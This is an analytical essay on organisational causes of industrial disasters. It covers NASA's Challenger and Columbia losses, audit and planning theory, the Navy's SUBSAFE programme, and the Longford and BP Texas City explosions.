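The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the segments of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through one joint. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognise the fault in the joint, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

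In December 1982, NASA listed the booster's O-ring seal as a part with no back-up whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After finding damage to a second, inner seal in 1985, it placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, imposed the constraint and then waived it for six consecutive flights. Before each launch, NASA held a readiness review at four levels, starting with written certificates from the contractors. The Presidential Commission found that NASA had followed this procedure for *Challenger*, but that the paperwork, several inches thick, did not mention the O-ring problem.

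On the evening before Challenger's launch, the forecast was for about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference that it should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any previous flight. Far more soot had got past the O-rings on that flight than on others. But some had also got past them on a flight at 75°F, and when NASA asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify the effect of cold, he couldn't. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. During it, a senior executive told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching.

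Lund testified that the company had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly. That night its staff found themselves trying to prove that the booster would fail, but they had no proof. NASA's most basic safety rule was reversed during a telephone call, without anyone changing a document.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research on the Challenger disaster expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that she learned from the records that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making procedure. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she called what she had found the normalization of deviance.

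After a shuttle flight, engineers inspected the joints and found damage that the design did not allow for. They analysed it, either made a repair or concluded that there was enough safety margin, and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle flew again and returned. When they next found damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Each decision had a written justification, but the standard for acceptable damage loosened slightly each time.

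*System Effects*, a later chapter by Vaughan, explains why the warnings didn't interrupt the cycle. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one without. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually the damage was so frequent that it looked normal. NASA stopped flying for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its budget and schedule left little time or money to study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior reviewers depended on the project team's analysis, so each level of review tended to approve the conclusions of the one below. Because they had followed all the rules, people were also convinced that they had done everything possible.

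The commission and Vaughan disagree about what senior managers knew. The commission found that they were unaware of the joint's recent history, while Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the erosion and that the question was how they classified it. Both may be partly right, because a manager could know that O-rings eroded without having heard of the constraint or the waivers. Vaughan's account seems stronger for the years before the launch than for the evening before it, when Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle projects office, decided by his own testimony not to pass the engineers' concerns to the next level.

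In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the wing. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found the same organisational causes as in the loss of *Challenger*. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents, so the finding is weaker confirmation of her account than it looks. The repeat is still striking, because the commission that investigated *Challenger* had asked for a safety office with authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA created the office, but left safety staff at each centre dependent on money from the activities they were supposed to check.

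### Power and Clarke: paperwork that reassures

Reviews and plans can also lose their connection with the hazard because they serve another purpose. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made this argument about auditing in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. Auditors cannot watch everything an organisation does, so they examine its system of control, looking for procedures, records and internal checks. The organisation learns to produce these. It may keep them separate from the real work, which Power called decoupling, or the need to satisfy auditors may reshape the work itself, which he called colonisation. In both cases, outsiders can be reassured without learning much. When an audit misses something serious, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

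Kroll and colleagues cite Power on risk controls that have become disconnected from reducing risk. Occidental's audit of hundreds of permits fits this description well, as does the Buncefield audit, which did not check whether anyone used the system. But Power's evidence came mostly from finance and public services, and he did not measure how often audits have this problem. His argument is strongest against audits of documents, and weaker against audits in which the auditor picks a valve and asks to see it tested.

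In his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*, the American sociologist Lee Clarke called emergency plans "fantasy documents" when they cover events that nobody has the experience or means to manage. His cases included civil defence against nuclear war, the evacuation of Long Island after a reactor accident, and the clean-up of a large oil spill in Alaska. Planners facing such events model them on familiar ones, treating an evacuation from radiation as a heavy rush hour, or a huge spill as a small one that needs more boats. The plan then reassures regulators and the public that experts have the matter under control.

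In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Under the Alaskan response plan, equipment was supposed to reach the scene within five hours, but it took more than twice that long, and crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

Clarke thought many planners sincerely believed their plans. This made the plans more dangerous, because an organisation that thinks it can clean up a spill has less reason to avoid one. But it is easier to identify a plan as fantasy after it fails than before. Even a poor plan may lead an organisation to buy response boats, and a realistic drill can show which parts of the plan would not work.

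### Can organisation prevent these accidents?

Perrow thought that for some technologies better management would never be enough to prevent major accidents. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents* grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

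Perrow described two properties that make some systems prone to accidents. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, there is little slack or time, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses. Perrow argued that an organisation cannot do both well, so a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that no rule or safety device would have prevented. Extra safety devices can increase the risk by adding complexity.

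Passages quoted in *Barry Turner* show that Perrow's claim was narrower than it is often taken to be. Perrow found that most accidents in risky systems came from a preventable major failure, and that unexpected interactions of small failures explained "a substantial minority". He later wrote that the vast majority of disasters had organisational and social causes. Buncefield, where a gauge had stuck 14 times, was not inevitable in Perrow's sense. Turner and his co-author Nick Pidgeon found it difficult to apply complexity and coupling as separate measures, and thought Perrow's theory too deterministic.

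A group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Todd La Porte, studied organisations that seemed to do what Perrow thought impossible. They observed American air traffic control, an electricity company and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, all of which did hazardous work with very few serious failures. According to Reason, their main finding was that the same people worked under three structures of authority. In routine periods they followed rank and standard procedures. When the pace rose, authority passed to whoever had the relevant skill. In a recognised emergency, everyone switched to rehearsed duties.

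In air traffic control, when a controller had too many aircraft on the screen, colleagues would gather silently behind them, point at dangers, and drift away once the load eased. On aircraft carriers, even the most junior sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to halt flight operations if they saw a hazard. These arrangements answer Perrow's dilemma because the organisation switches between central control and local judgement instead of choosing one.

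The Berkeley group chose organisations for their success, so its evidence has the opposite bias to that of accident inquiries. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell which of the organisations' habits made them reliable. An aircraft carrier also trains constantly at public expense and has no competitors pushing it to cut costs.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He considered it a favourable case for the Berkeley group because the forces were disciplined and the stakes were high. There had been no accidental nuclear war, but the archives contained a disturbing number of close calls. On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin,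 faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as the order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway and flashing his headlights.

Sagan also found that back-ups could create dangers. From the 1960s a bomber carrying nuclear weapons circled near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that its crew could report whether a loss of contact with the radar meant an attack. In January 1968 the bomber on this duty crashed on the ice a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, losing both at once could have looked like the attack they were there to detect.

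Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow better. A defender of the Berkeley view could answer that the officer in the car showed exactly the kind of reliable improvisation that the theory describes. The disagreement depends heavily on whether one counts a near miss as a failure, because every barrier but the last failed, or as a success, because the last one held. Sagan's evidence does rule out the more reassuring version of the Berkeley view, in which a disciplined organisation with a clean record has its hazards under control.

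Some accidents may be impossible for any organisation to foresee. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) uses the Aloha Airlines flight whose fuselage tore open in 1988 to argue that failures can happen without anyone making an error, because engineering knowledge is incomplete. This limits what a safety management system can be expected to prevent, but it does not excuse an organisation for ignoring hazards it has already recorded.

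### SUBSAFE: documents that work

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, relies on more paperwork than almost any system described so far, and it has an excellent record. The Navy created it after USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people on board. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), given to a congressional committee, describes what the Navy thinks happened, though the exact cause is unknown.

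*Thresher* had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, the Navy tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent were substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. One or more probably failed and flooded the engine room. Spray short-circuited the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

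The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months. It covers only what keeps water out of a submarine and what lets it surface after flooding. Fire, weapons and the reactor come under other programmes. SUBSAFE certification depends on "objective quality evidence", such as weld records, pressure-test results and the signature of the person who did the work. If the evidence for a part is missing, the Navy cannot certify the work, however good it is and whoever did it. The same applies to repairs, where staff must document what they disturbed and show that they restored it.

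The Navy's documents have force because the Navy divides authority over them among three parties. The technical authority sets the standards and decides on any exception. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and compliance, and a separate safety and quality office runs the audits. Any of the three can stop a certification until the Navy has resolved its concern. At NASA, by contrast, Mulloy both managed the booster project and waived its launch constraint. The Navy's arrangement is also at odds with Rasmussen's expectation that modern regulation would make separate safety organisations obsolete.

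SUBSAFE's auditors inspect a sample of the installed equipment as well as the records, and watch work in progress. Everyone involved also attends annual training about *Thresher*, which includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion*, in May 1968 with 99 men. Sullivan testified that *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE certified and that the Navy has never lost a submarine that was. The loss therefore does not count against SUBSAFE, although some accounts say it does because the programme already existed. Sullivan also said that the programme would not have prevented the loss. That is harder to accept, since NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs SUBSAFE, says the cause of the sinking is unknown.

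The record is impressive even with *Scorpion* included. At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in the 40 years to 2003. Even if better designs alone had halved that rate, about seven losses would still have been likely, and the chance of one or none would have been around 1 per cent, so luck is a poor explanation. The figures cannot separate the effect of SUBSAFE from that of everything else that changed after 1963, but they are far better evidence than a single plant's decade without a major accident.

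SUBSAFE has also drifted from its own standards. In the mid-1980s, audits and equipment failures led the Navy to review the whole programme, and the loss of *Challenger* added urgency. The reviewers found complacency after years of success, and some staff had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy had set up an independent submarine safety office in September 1985, and after the review it again insisted on strict compliance. It caught the problem before losing a certified submarine, which suggests that organisations can resist the drift Rasmussen and Vaughan described, although the pressure towards it is constant.

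NASA began studying the Navy's methods in August 2002. Forty Navy staff were at Kennedy Space Center for briefings the week *Columbia* launched on its last flight in January 2003. Sullivan, whose office was SUBSAFE's technical authority, had an interest in praising the programme, but he told the committee that staff cuts made him worry about whether the Navy could keep providing adequate technical support and oversight for submarine work.

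## The Longford and Texas City explosions, 1998 and 2005

An audit prevents accidents only if the auditors find the problem and somebody fixes it. In the 1980s, reviewers found complacency in the US Navy's submarine programme, and the Navy tightened the programme. At Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia, auditors praised the safety management system about six months before the 1998 explosion. At BP's refinery in Texas City, auditors and consultants reported dangerous conditions year after year from 2002. Managers accepted much of what was reported, but there was still an explosion at the refinery in March 2005.

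### How the Longford plant failed

Gas plant 1 at Longford, Victoria, dated from 1969. It washed natural gas with chilled oil, which absorbed the heavier hydrocarbons, then heated the oil to drive them off so that the oil could be reused. A heat exchanger in this circuit, GP905, used warm oil to heat the liquid at the bottom of a tower. The exchanger normally ran at about 100°C, according to the coroner's findings in *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*.

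On the night of 24 September 1998, an unusually large amount of liquid arrived with the gas. A valve that controlled the temperature in one of the absorbing towers had been faulty for at least ten days, so operators were working a bypass by hand. They did not keep the tower warm enough. Cold liquid built up until it spilled into the oil circuit, and this stopped the pumps that circulated the warm oil. An automatic shutdown kept the pumps off, and neither of the operators involved knew how to override it.

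Cold liquid kept flowing through GP905 with nothing to heat it. After about four hours, ice had formed on the pipework and the vessel may have been as cold as −48°C, a temperature at which steel is brittle. The staff were more worried about a second heat exchanger nearby, which had started to leak, and they decided to warm it by restarting the flow of warm oil. The oil also entered GP905, where it heated some of the metal while the rest stayed cold. A temperature difference of about 20°C was enough to crack the vessel open at one end, though the cold alone would probably not have broken it.

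This happened at 12.26 pm on 25 September. A cloud of vapour drifted about 170 metres to heaters with open flames and caught fire. Peter Wilson and John Lowery died, and eight colleagues were hurt. The fire burned for two days, fed by pipes that connected the site's three gas plants, and Victoria lost its main gas supply for about two weeks. *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*, a page from the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience, puts the number of affected households at 1.4 million and the cost at about A$1.3 billion.

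The people dealing with the leak had more than 200 years of combined experience at Longford. According to the judge who later sentenced Esso, only one man recognised the danger, a fitter named Vandersteen who had learned about cold metal in the Navy. He left the area by bicycle just before the explosion.

### The missing study and the missing engineers

The standard way to find a hazard like this is a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team works through the plant one section at a time, asking what would happen if the flow stopped, the level rose or the temperature fell. Esso did HAZOPs of Longford's two newer gas plants in 1994 and of its crude oil plant in 1995. It planned one for gas plant 1 in 1995 and included the cost in its budgets up to 1998, but never carried it out.

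The state government appointed a Royal Commission, which published its findings in June 1999 as *The Esso Longford gas plant accident* (Dawson, 1999). The Commission thought it inconceivable that a HAZOP would have missed the danger of losing the warm oil. Investigators from Exxon, Esso's American parent, concluded only that a detailed study might have identified the low-temperature hazard, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999).

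The Commission heard no satisfactory reason why Esso had put off the HAZOP study. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who gave expert evidence to the inquiry, attributes the delay, the maintenance backlog and the removal of engineers from the site to the same cost-cutting in the 1990s (*An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*, 2003).

Esso had done a less detailed risk assessment of gas plant 1 in 1994. It concentrated on broken equipment and operator error, and included no scenario in which a process ran too cold or a flow stopped. The assessors noticed that the emergency shutdown system could not isolate most of the vessels inside the plant from one another. Esso appears to have done nothing about it. The Commission thought quick isolation would have kept the fire much smaller.

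In 1992 Esso moved its engineers from the Longford plant to Melbourne, about two hours away by road. Esso told the Commission that the move had no bearing on the accident, because the engineers could monitor the plant through a data link and the plant manager was an engineer. But the link carried only about 30 per cent of gas plant 1's instrument readings. The rest went onto paper charts, which operators threw away after use.

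The Commission found that operators had lost the informal conversations through which engineers pass on what they know, and that no experienced engineer was on site on the day of the explosion. Esso had also not assessed the risks of moving its engineers off site, which the Commission thought the company's own management-of-change procedure required. Hopkins goes further, arguing that engineers on site would have corrected the design problems that led operators to run the plant routinely with alarms sounding, and would have warned against putting warm oil into a frozen vessel. That is plausible, but it assumes that an engineer with the relevant knowledge would have been present when needed.

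### An audit with only good news

Exxon had developed its safety management system, the Operations Integrity Management System (OIMS), after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989. OIMS had 11 elements and covered much the same topics as the American process safety standard. Specialists regarded it as world-class, and another major oil company copied it extensively.

In March and April 1998 an outside team assessed how Esso was applying OIMS and concluded that it was doing so successfully, with a high level of management involvement. Hopkins identifies two things the team missed. Gas plant 1 had never had a HAZOP, although Exxon's policy favoured doing one at every existing plant, and staff were not using the incident-reporting system for serious process upsets, even when a plant shut down.

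On 28 August 1998, gas plant 1 at Longford lost its warm oil flow, and ice formed on pipes that were normally too hot to touch. The plant survived, and nobody reported the event. An investigation would probably have led to a procedure and training for the same situation, which recurred four weeks later.

According to Hopkins, staff did not report the August incident because Esso measured safety by its rate of lost-time injuries (injuries that keep someone off work), which it had cut almost to zero. Employees therefore used the reporting system for events that had hurt someone or might have. Hopkins also argued that this measure led maintenance staff to give priority to faults that could cause slips, trips and falls, which delayed repair of the faulty temperature valve. The Commission, however, found that Esso's maintenance practices had not contributed to the accident.

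Hopkins draws a general rule from the audit: "Any audit which conveys only good news is a bad audit." A plant with thousands of parts and hundreds of staff will always have some faults, so an audit that finds none has missed some. The rule would be wrong only for a faultless plant. Board members can apply it without knowing any chemistry.

The Royal Commission accepted that the principles behind OIMS might be world-class, but found the system repetitive, circular and full of unnecessary cross-references, and its language often impenetrable. The Commission had the impression that administering OIMS had taken on "a life of its own, divorced from operations in the field".

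The operating manual in the control room was part of OIMS, yet it did not mention the loss of warm oil, give the safe temperatures for GP905 or explain how to start up and shut down the plant. Esso had written a great deal about how to manage safety but very little about the hazard itself, so the failure at Longford lay partly in the documents and not only in people ignoring them.

Esso blamed the operators. The Commission found that the "real causes" were inadequate training and procedures, and treated factors such as the missing HAZOP as contributory. Hopkins points out that the Commission had to consider Esso's liability under Victorian law, which these two failures most clearly established. He prefers to map every condition without which the accident would not have happened, from the valve up to the market. This leads him to reject Charles Perrow's pessimism about complex systems, because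 if an accident needs many conditions at once, removing any one of them would prevent it. Like Turner's theory, this approach is easier to apply after an accident than before one.

A jury convicted Esso of breaching safety law, and in July 2001 the judge imposed a record fine. Before the explosion, Victoria had applied its safety-case rules to the offshore platforms that supplied Longford and the pipelines leaving it, but not to the plant itself. Hopkins thinks a safety case would almost certainly have forced Esso to do the HAZOP. Victoria introduced a safety-case requirement for plants of this kind in 2000.

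### Texas City: the overfilled tower

BP took over the Texas City refinery, the third largest in the United States, when it merged with Amoco in 1999. The explosion there on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The main account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot fine anyone.

Operators were restarting a distillation tower 170 feet (52 metres) tall after maintenance. Liquid should have flowed in and out continuously, keeping the level at about 6.5 feet, but the control-room operator kept the outlet valve closed while the pumps filled the tower for more than three hours. He believed he had been told not to send liquid to the storage tanks, which were nearly full. Shift managers had agreed that morning not to start the unit, but nobody told the crew. The night shift had already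 put liquid into the tower and other equipment and left a single vague line in the logbook.

The level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower. It was also miscalibrated, using settings from a data sheet that had probably not changed since about 1975. Once liquid covered the gauge completely, the reading depended on the liquid's density, not its depth. The liquid became less dense as it warmed, so the reading fell while the tower filled.

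| Time | Level on the gauge | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11.16 am | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11.50 am | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12.42 pm | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1.04 pm | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The operator expected the level to drop during heating, so the reading looked right to him. One high-level alarm had sounded at 3.09 am and stayed on. The backup alarm never worked. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to use for years.

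Comparing the flows into and out of the tower would have revealed the error. Liquid was entering at about 20,000 barrels a day, and a faulty meter showed about 4,100 leaving. Even by these readings, the tower was gaining nearly 16,000 barrels a day, or roughly 2,000 barrels in three hours. But the control system displayed the two flows on different screens, and the start-up procedure did not tell operators to compare them. The operator was also running two other process units. The crew had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and the only supervisor who knew the unit well had left at 10.47 am for a family emergency.

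At 1.14 pm liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower. Its weight raised the pressure at the relief valves far below, and they opened for six minutes, sending the liquid to a drum with a chimney open to the air. The drum's design dated from the 1950s. Amoco had replaced the original in 1997 with similar equipment, which was too small and had no flare to burn off what escaped. Liquid shot out of the chimney, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) estimated that about 7,600 gallons escaped in just under two minutes. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour at about 1.20 pm.

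All the dead were contractors working in or near office trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum. Most of them had no need to be near the unit that day. BP's rules required a safety review before a start-up, in which managers had to clear non-essential people from the area, but nobody carried out the review.

Following the procedures would probably have prevented the explosion, as BP initially emphasised, but start-ups had regularly departed from them over the previous five years. The CSB examined computer records of 19 start-ups from that period, including the one that ended in the explosion. The liquid rose above the range of the gauge in 15 of them, and both the level and the pressure stayed within their limits in only one. Operators preferred a high level because a low one could damage the furnace, and the procedure did not warn them of the danger of overfilling. Managers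 had the records but said they did not know about the deviations. This is close to Vaughan's normalization of deviance, except that NASA engineers wrote a justification for each departure and nobody at Texas City did.

### The paper record and the plant

BP's safety documents for Texas City recorded some real successes, but they also listed many precautions as taken when staff had not taken them. The table compares entries in the CSB report with what investigators found.

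| On paper | At the plant |
|---|---|
| In July 2004 managers reported a "best ever" injury rate | Loss-of-containment incidents, in which a substance escapes from its equipment, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004 |
| Company rules required staff to investigate incidents and correct the causes | By the end of 2004 the site had closed 33 per cent of the resulting actions |
| Managers certified the start-up procedure as current every year | Operators had departed from it in most of the previous start-ups |
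| A supervisor initialled that all control valves had been tested | Operators had told the same supervisor that one valve did not move |
| A supervisor initialled that the alarm checks were complete | The supervisor had stopped the technicians before they tested most of the alarms |
| A trainee initialled that staffing was adequate | Nobody had assessed it, and the trainee was following a supervisor's instructions |

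The rise in loss-of-containment incidents is too large to be chance. If incidents happened independently at a steady rate of about 500 a year, two yearly totals would rarely differ by more than about 60, but these differed by 208. Better reporting is unlikely to explain the rise, because the site's business plan listed failure to report incidents, "in fear of consequences", as a safety risk.

These entries would have satisfied an auditor who did not look at the equipment. The refinery's maintenance software also let staff close a work order without making the repair. The required study of the tower's pressure-relief system was 13 years overdue, and BP could not give the CSB any evidence that anyone had done it.

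BP's hazard analyses at Texas City also raise some doubt about how much a HAZOP would have helped at Longford. BP analysed the unit's hazards, as American law required, and revised the analysis several times, but its teams never recognised that overfilling the tower could cause liquid to escape from the drum. As a result, nobody classed the level gauge as critical or prioritised its maintenance.

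### What BP did with the bad news

BP had repeatedly examined its Texas City refinery for problems before the 2005 explosion. In 2002 a new site director found the refinery "in complete decline" and commissioned a study, whose findings reached executives in London. The study warned of a possible major accident, noting more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000 and 2001. A follow-up analysis attributed the problems to a decade of shrinking maintenance budgets. An audit in 2003 found the equipment in poor condition and recommended that managers stop tolerating overdue safety work.

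The Texas City refinery had three major accidents in 2004. A furnace pipe burst and caused a fire that cost $30 million, a contractor died in a fall, and hot water and steam killed two workers. That November, managers showed supervisors photographs of the 23 people who had died at the site since 1974 and told them in a slide that Texas City was not a safe place to work.

Late in 2004, consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. They reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", strongest among those who worked closest to the equipment. Many workers thought their managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. The consultants' explanation was that managers were judged on injuries that happened while they were in charge, whereas neglected maintenance might not cause harm until someone else had taken over.

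The refinery's manager accepted the Telos findings and admitted responsibility. But when he summarised them for supervisors on 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, he also told them that the year's safety performance so far might be the best ever. Two days earlier, the site's safety department had issued a business plan that listed a death at the refinery within 12 to 18 months as a key risk.

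Managers responded to these warnings, but mostly by addressing a narrower problem than the reports had described. The 2002 study had found weaknesses in both the process units and the supporting infrastructure, such as docks, storage tanks and utilities. The programme that followed dealt mainly with infrastructure. After the 2003 audit criticised management for leaving major risks unaddressed, the site introduced a programme to make workers obey the rules. In 2004 staff recorded 48,000 observations of their colleagues' behaviour at work, but these did not typically cover process safety.

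Budget cuts were the other obstacle. In 1999 BP's chief executive set a target of cutting cash costs by at least 25 per cent from their 1998 level. One refinery manager considered this unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Texas City made nearly all of it, partly by reducing training, inspection and maintenance. In late 2004, after that year's fatal accidents, executives asked for another 25 per cent cut for 2005. The Texas City manager objected and won back less than half of the money.

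BP's executives had a commercial argument for cutting Texas City's budget. The refinery used more capital than its share of the company's refining profits seemed to justify, and industry comparisons showed that it spent more on maintenance than similar refineries. Its maintenance spending had risen by 33 per cent in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Emergency repairs are expensive, so a neglected refinery can appear to overspend in such comparisons, and cutting its budget then makes the neglect worse.

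### Bonuses and reporting lines

BP's pay scheme rewarded low injury rates but not process safety. In the Texas City refinery's bonus plan, cost leadership counted for 50 per cent and safety for 10 per cent. For 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, the number of work injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year. Managers' individual performance contracts included other safety measures, such as vehicle accidents, but none for process safety. BP increased the site's bonus scores despite the three deaths in 2004.

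The injury rate is a poor guide to process safety because it consists almost entirely of frequent, minor injuries. BP's version gave a death the same weight as any other recordable injury, and a stuck valve or an overfilled tower counted only if it hurt someone. Determining whether injury rates and the risk of explosions usually diverge would require data from many companies, not just two accidents.

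The injury rate also affected decisions by BP's senior leaders. They had read of fires, deaths and a frightened workforce at Texas City. The executive responsible for safety across BP's refineries said they had considered intervening further there, but did not because injury rates had improved.

Little safety information reached the top of BP. Company policy required the head of each business unit to send an annual safety report to the group chief executive. In practice, staff under the head of refining merged the reports into a summary for the next level, where other people merged it into another summary. The 2004 summary for the chief executive described real advances in safety and did not mention Texas City's three major accidents.

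Amoco had a central process safety group that reported to a senior vice president. BP broke it up after the merger and gave most of the work to individual sites. At Texas City, a manager and four coordinators oversaw 1,500 to 2,000 changes to the plant each year. They tracked process safety measures, but these did not count towards anyone's bonus.

Neither BP nor Esso treated reorganisation as a change that could be dangerous. The Texas City refinery had nine managers between 1997 and the explosion, and BP generally did not apply its management-of-change procedure to new organisational structures or budget cuts. This omission was common, and a 2002 survey cited by the US Chemical Safety Board found that only 44 per cent of chemical companies included organisational change in their procedures.

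### The Baker Panel

In August 2005 the CSB urged BP to appoint an independent panel to examine its safety management in North America. BP agreed and paid for an 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel studied all five of BP's American refineries but did not investigate the cause of the explosion. It reported in January 2007.

The panel found "material deficiencies" in process safety at every refinery it examined. Staff tolerated serious departures from safe practice, and BP relied so heavily on injury rates that it misjudged its process risks. In the panel's view, BP's structure had left it with "a number of weak process safety voices" that could not influence strategy. The board had not ensured that BP had an effective system for managing process safety. The panel's ten recommendations included clearer accountability for managers, better measures of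 process safety and closer monitoring by the board.

BP had been told much of this before. HSE had investigated three incidents in 2000 at BP's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, and concluded that the company needed a separate focus on major accidents. In 2004 three of BP's process safety engineers published an article on the lessons, one of which was that time lost to injuries is a poor measure of process safety. One of the engineers was Texas City's process safety manager, who had too little authority to act on the lessons.

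OSHA's inspectors had not recognised the danger before the explosion, but the agency later fined BP $21 million for 301 wilful violations. A CSB investigator said the accident would probably not have happened if BP had fully applied OSHA's process safety standard.

### Leading and lagging indicators

The CSB wanted companies to measure process safety directly, and asked the American Petroleum Institute and the United Steelworkers union to develop a common standard. The Institute published one in 2010 that sorts indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 count releases and their consequences, with the most serious in tier 1. Tier 3 covers challenges to the safety systems, such as a level that exceeds its safe limit. Tier 4 covers the company's own checks, such as those on maintenance and training.

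The top tiers are mainly lagging indicators and the bottom ones mainly leading indicators. At Texas City, the count of 607 releases gave a clear warning, although it was a lagging indicator, a type engineers often criticise for measuring the past. The 48,000 observations of workers' behaviour gave almost no warning, despite being a leading indicator. Whether a measure is leading or lagging matters less than whether it concerns the right hazard and counts events common enough to show a trend.

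Leading and lagging indicators are most useful together. For a high-level alarm, a leading indicator might be the share of tests that technicians completed on time, and a lagging indicator the number of times the alarm failed to sound. At Texas City, technicians tested the alarm on the chimney's drum in a way that the manufacturer advised against. Completing every test on time would therefore have given false reassurance, which only a count of the alarm's failures could have revealed.

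Companies can also improve the figures without improving the plant. In *The Long View on Longford*, a 2018 interview for IChemE, Britain's chemical engineering institution, Hopkins warned that some firms "manage the measure" by trying to avoid classifying incidents in the most serious tier and by suppressing bad news. Bonuses make this more tempting, and they were also why Texas City took injuries so seriously. A company that pays bonuses for process safety results therefore needs someone to check samples of the underlying records against the equipment.

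### Is "safety culture" an explanation?

The CSB blamed BP's safety culture, the first time it had examined a company's culture in an investigation. "Safety culture" is a vague term, since the definitions the CSB quotes range from the values and attitudes of a workforce to "the way we do things around here". The explanation is also circular if the accident is the only evidence that the culture was bad.

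Hopkins answers the first objection by defining culture as collective practices, which people can observe, rather than attitudes, which they have to infer. According to the CSB's summary of his account, culture follows what senior managers pay attention to, measure and fund. An investigator can check all of these in meeting minutes, pay contracts and budgets.

This definition shifts responsibility from workers to managers. Before the explosion, Texas City's managers had used "culture" to mean workers' willingness to obey rules. In 2001 they told staff that unsafe acts caused 90 per cent of injuries, and in 2004 they promised more punishment to create a "culture of discipline". In a lecture on Longford for the University of Aberdeen, Hopkins argued that if culture was the root cause there, it was the culture of management.

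The charge of circularity is weaker at Texas City than at most accident sites, because the evidence of a poor culture predates the explosion. The Telos consultants described the culture two months earlier, and the bonus formula was already on file. But the Baker Panel found similar weaknesses at BP's four other American refineries, which did not have a disaster on this scale. A poor culture may therefore raise the risk of an accident without showing where or when one will happen. More specific measures did distinguish Texas City. By August 2004 it accounted for over 90 per cent of that year's process safety losses at BP's refineries, and its equipment availability that year was among the worst in the country.

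Hopkins attributes the behavior of company leaders in the Longford case to market competition, which presses every company to cut costs. He does not expect executives to resist this pressure on their own, and concludes that governments must counter it through regulation.

Texas City offers limited evidence that people put more effort into work that affects their pay. In 2002 the site closed 95 per cent of its process safety actions. BP removed the closure rate from the bonus formula in 2003, and by 2004 the rate had fallen to 79 per cent. The site's process safety manager linked the fall to the bonus change, although tight budgets in the same years may also have contributed. Managers added the closure rate to the site's goals in early 2005, shortly before the explosion.

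## The Nimrod crash and the dispute over safety cases

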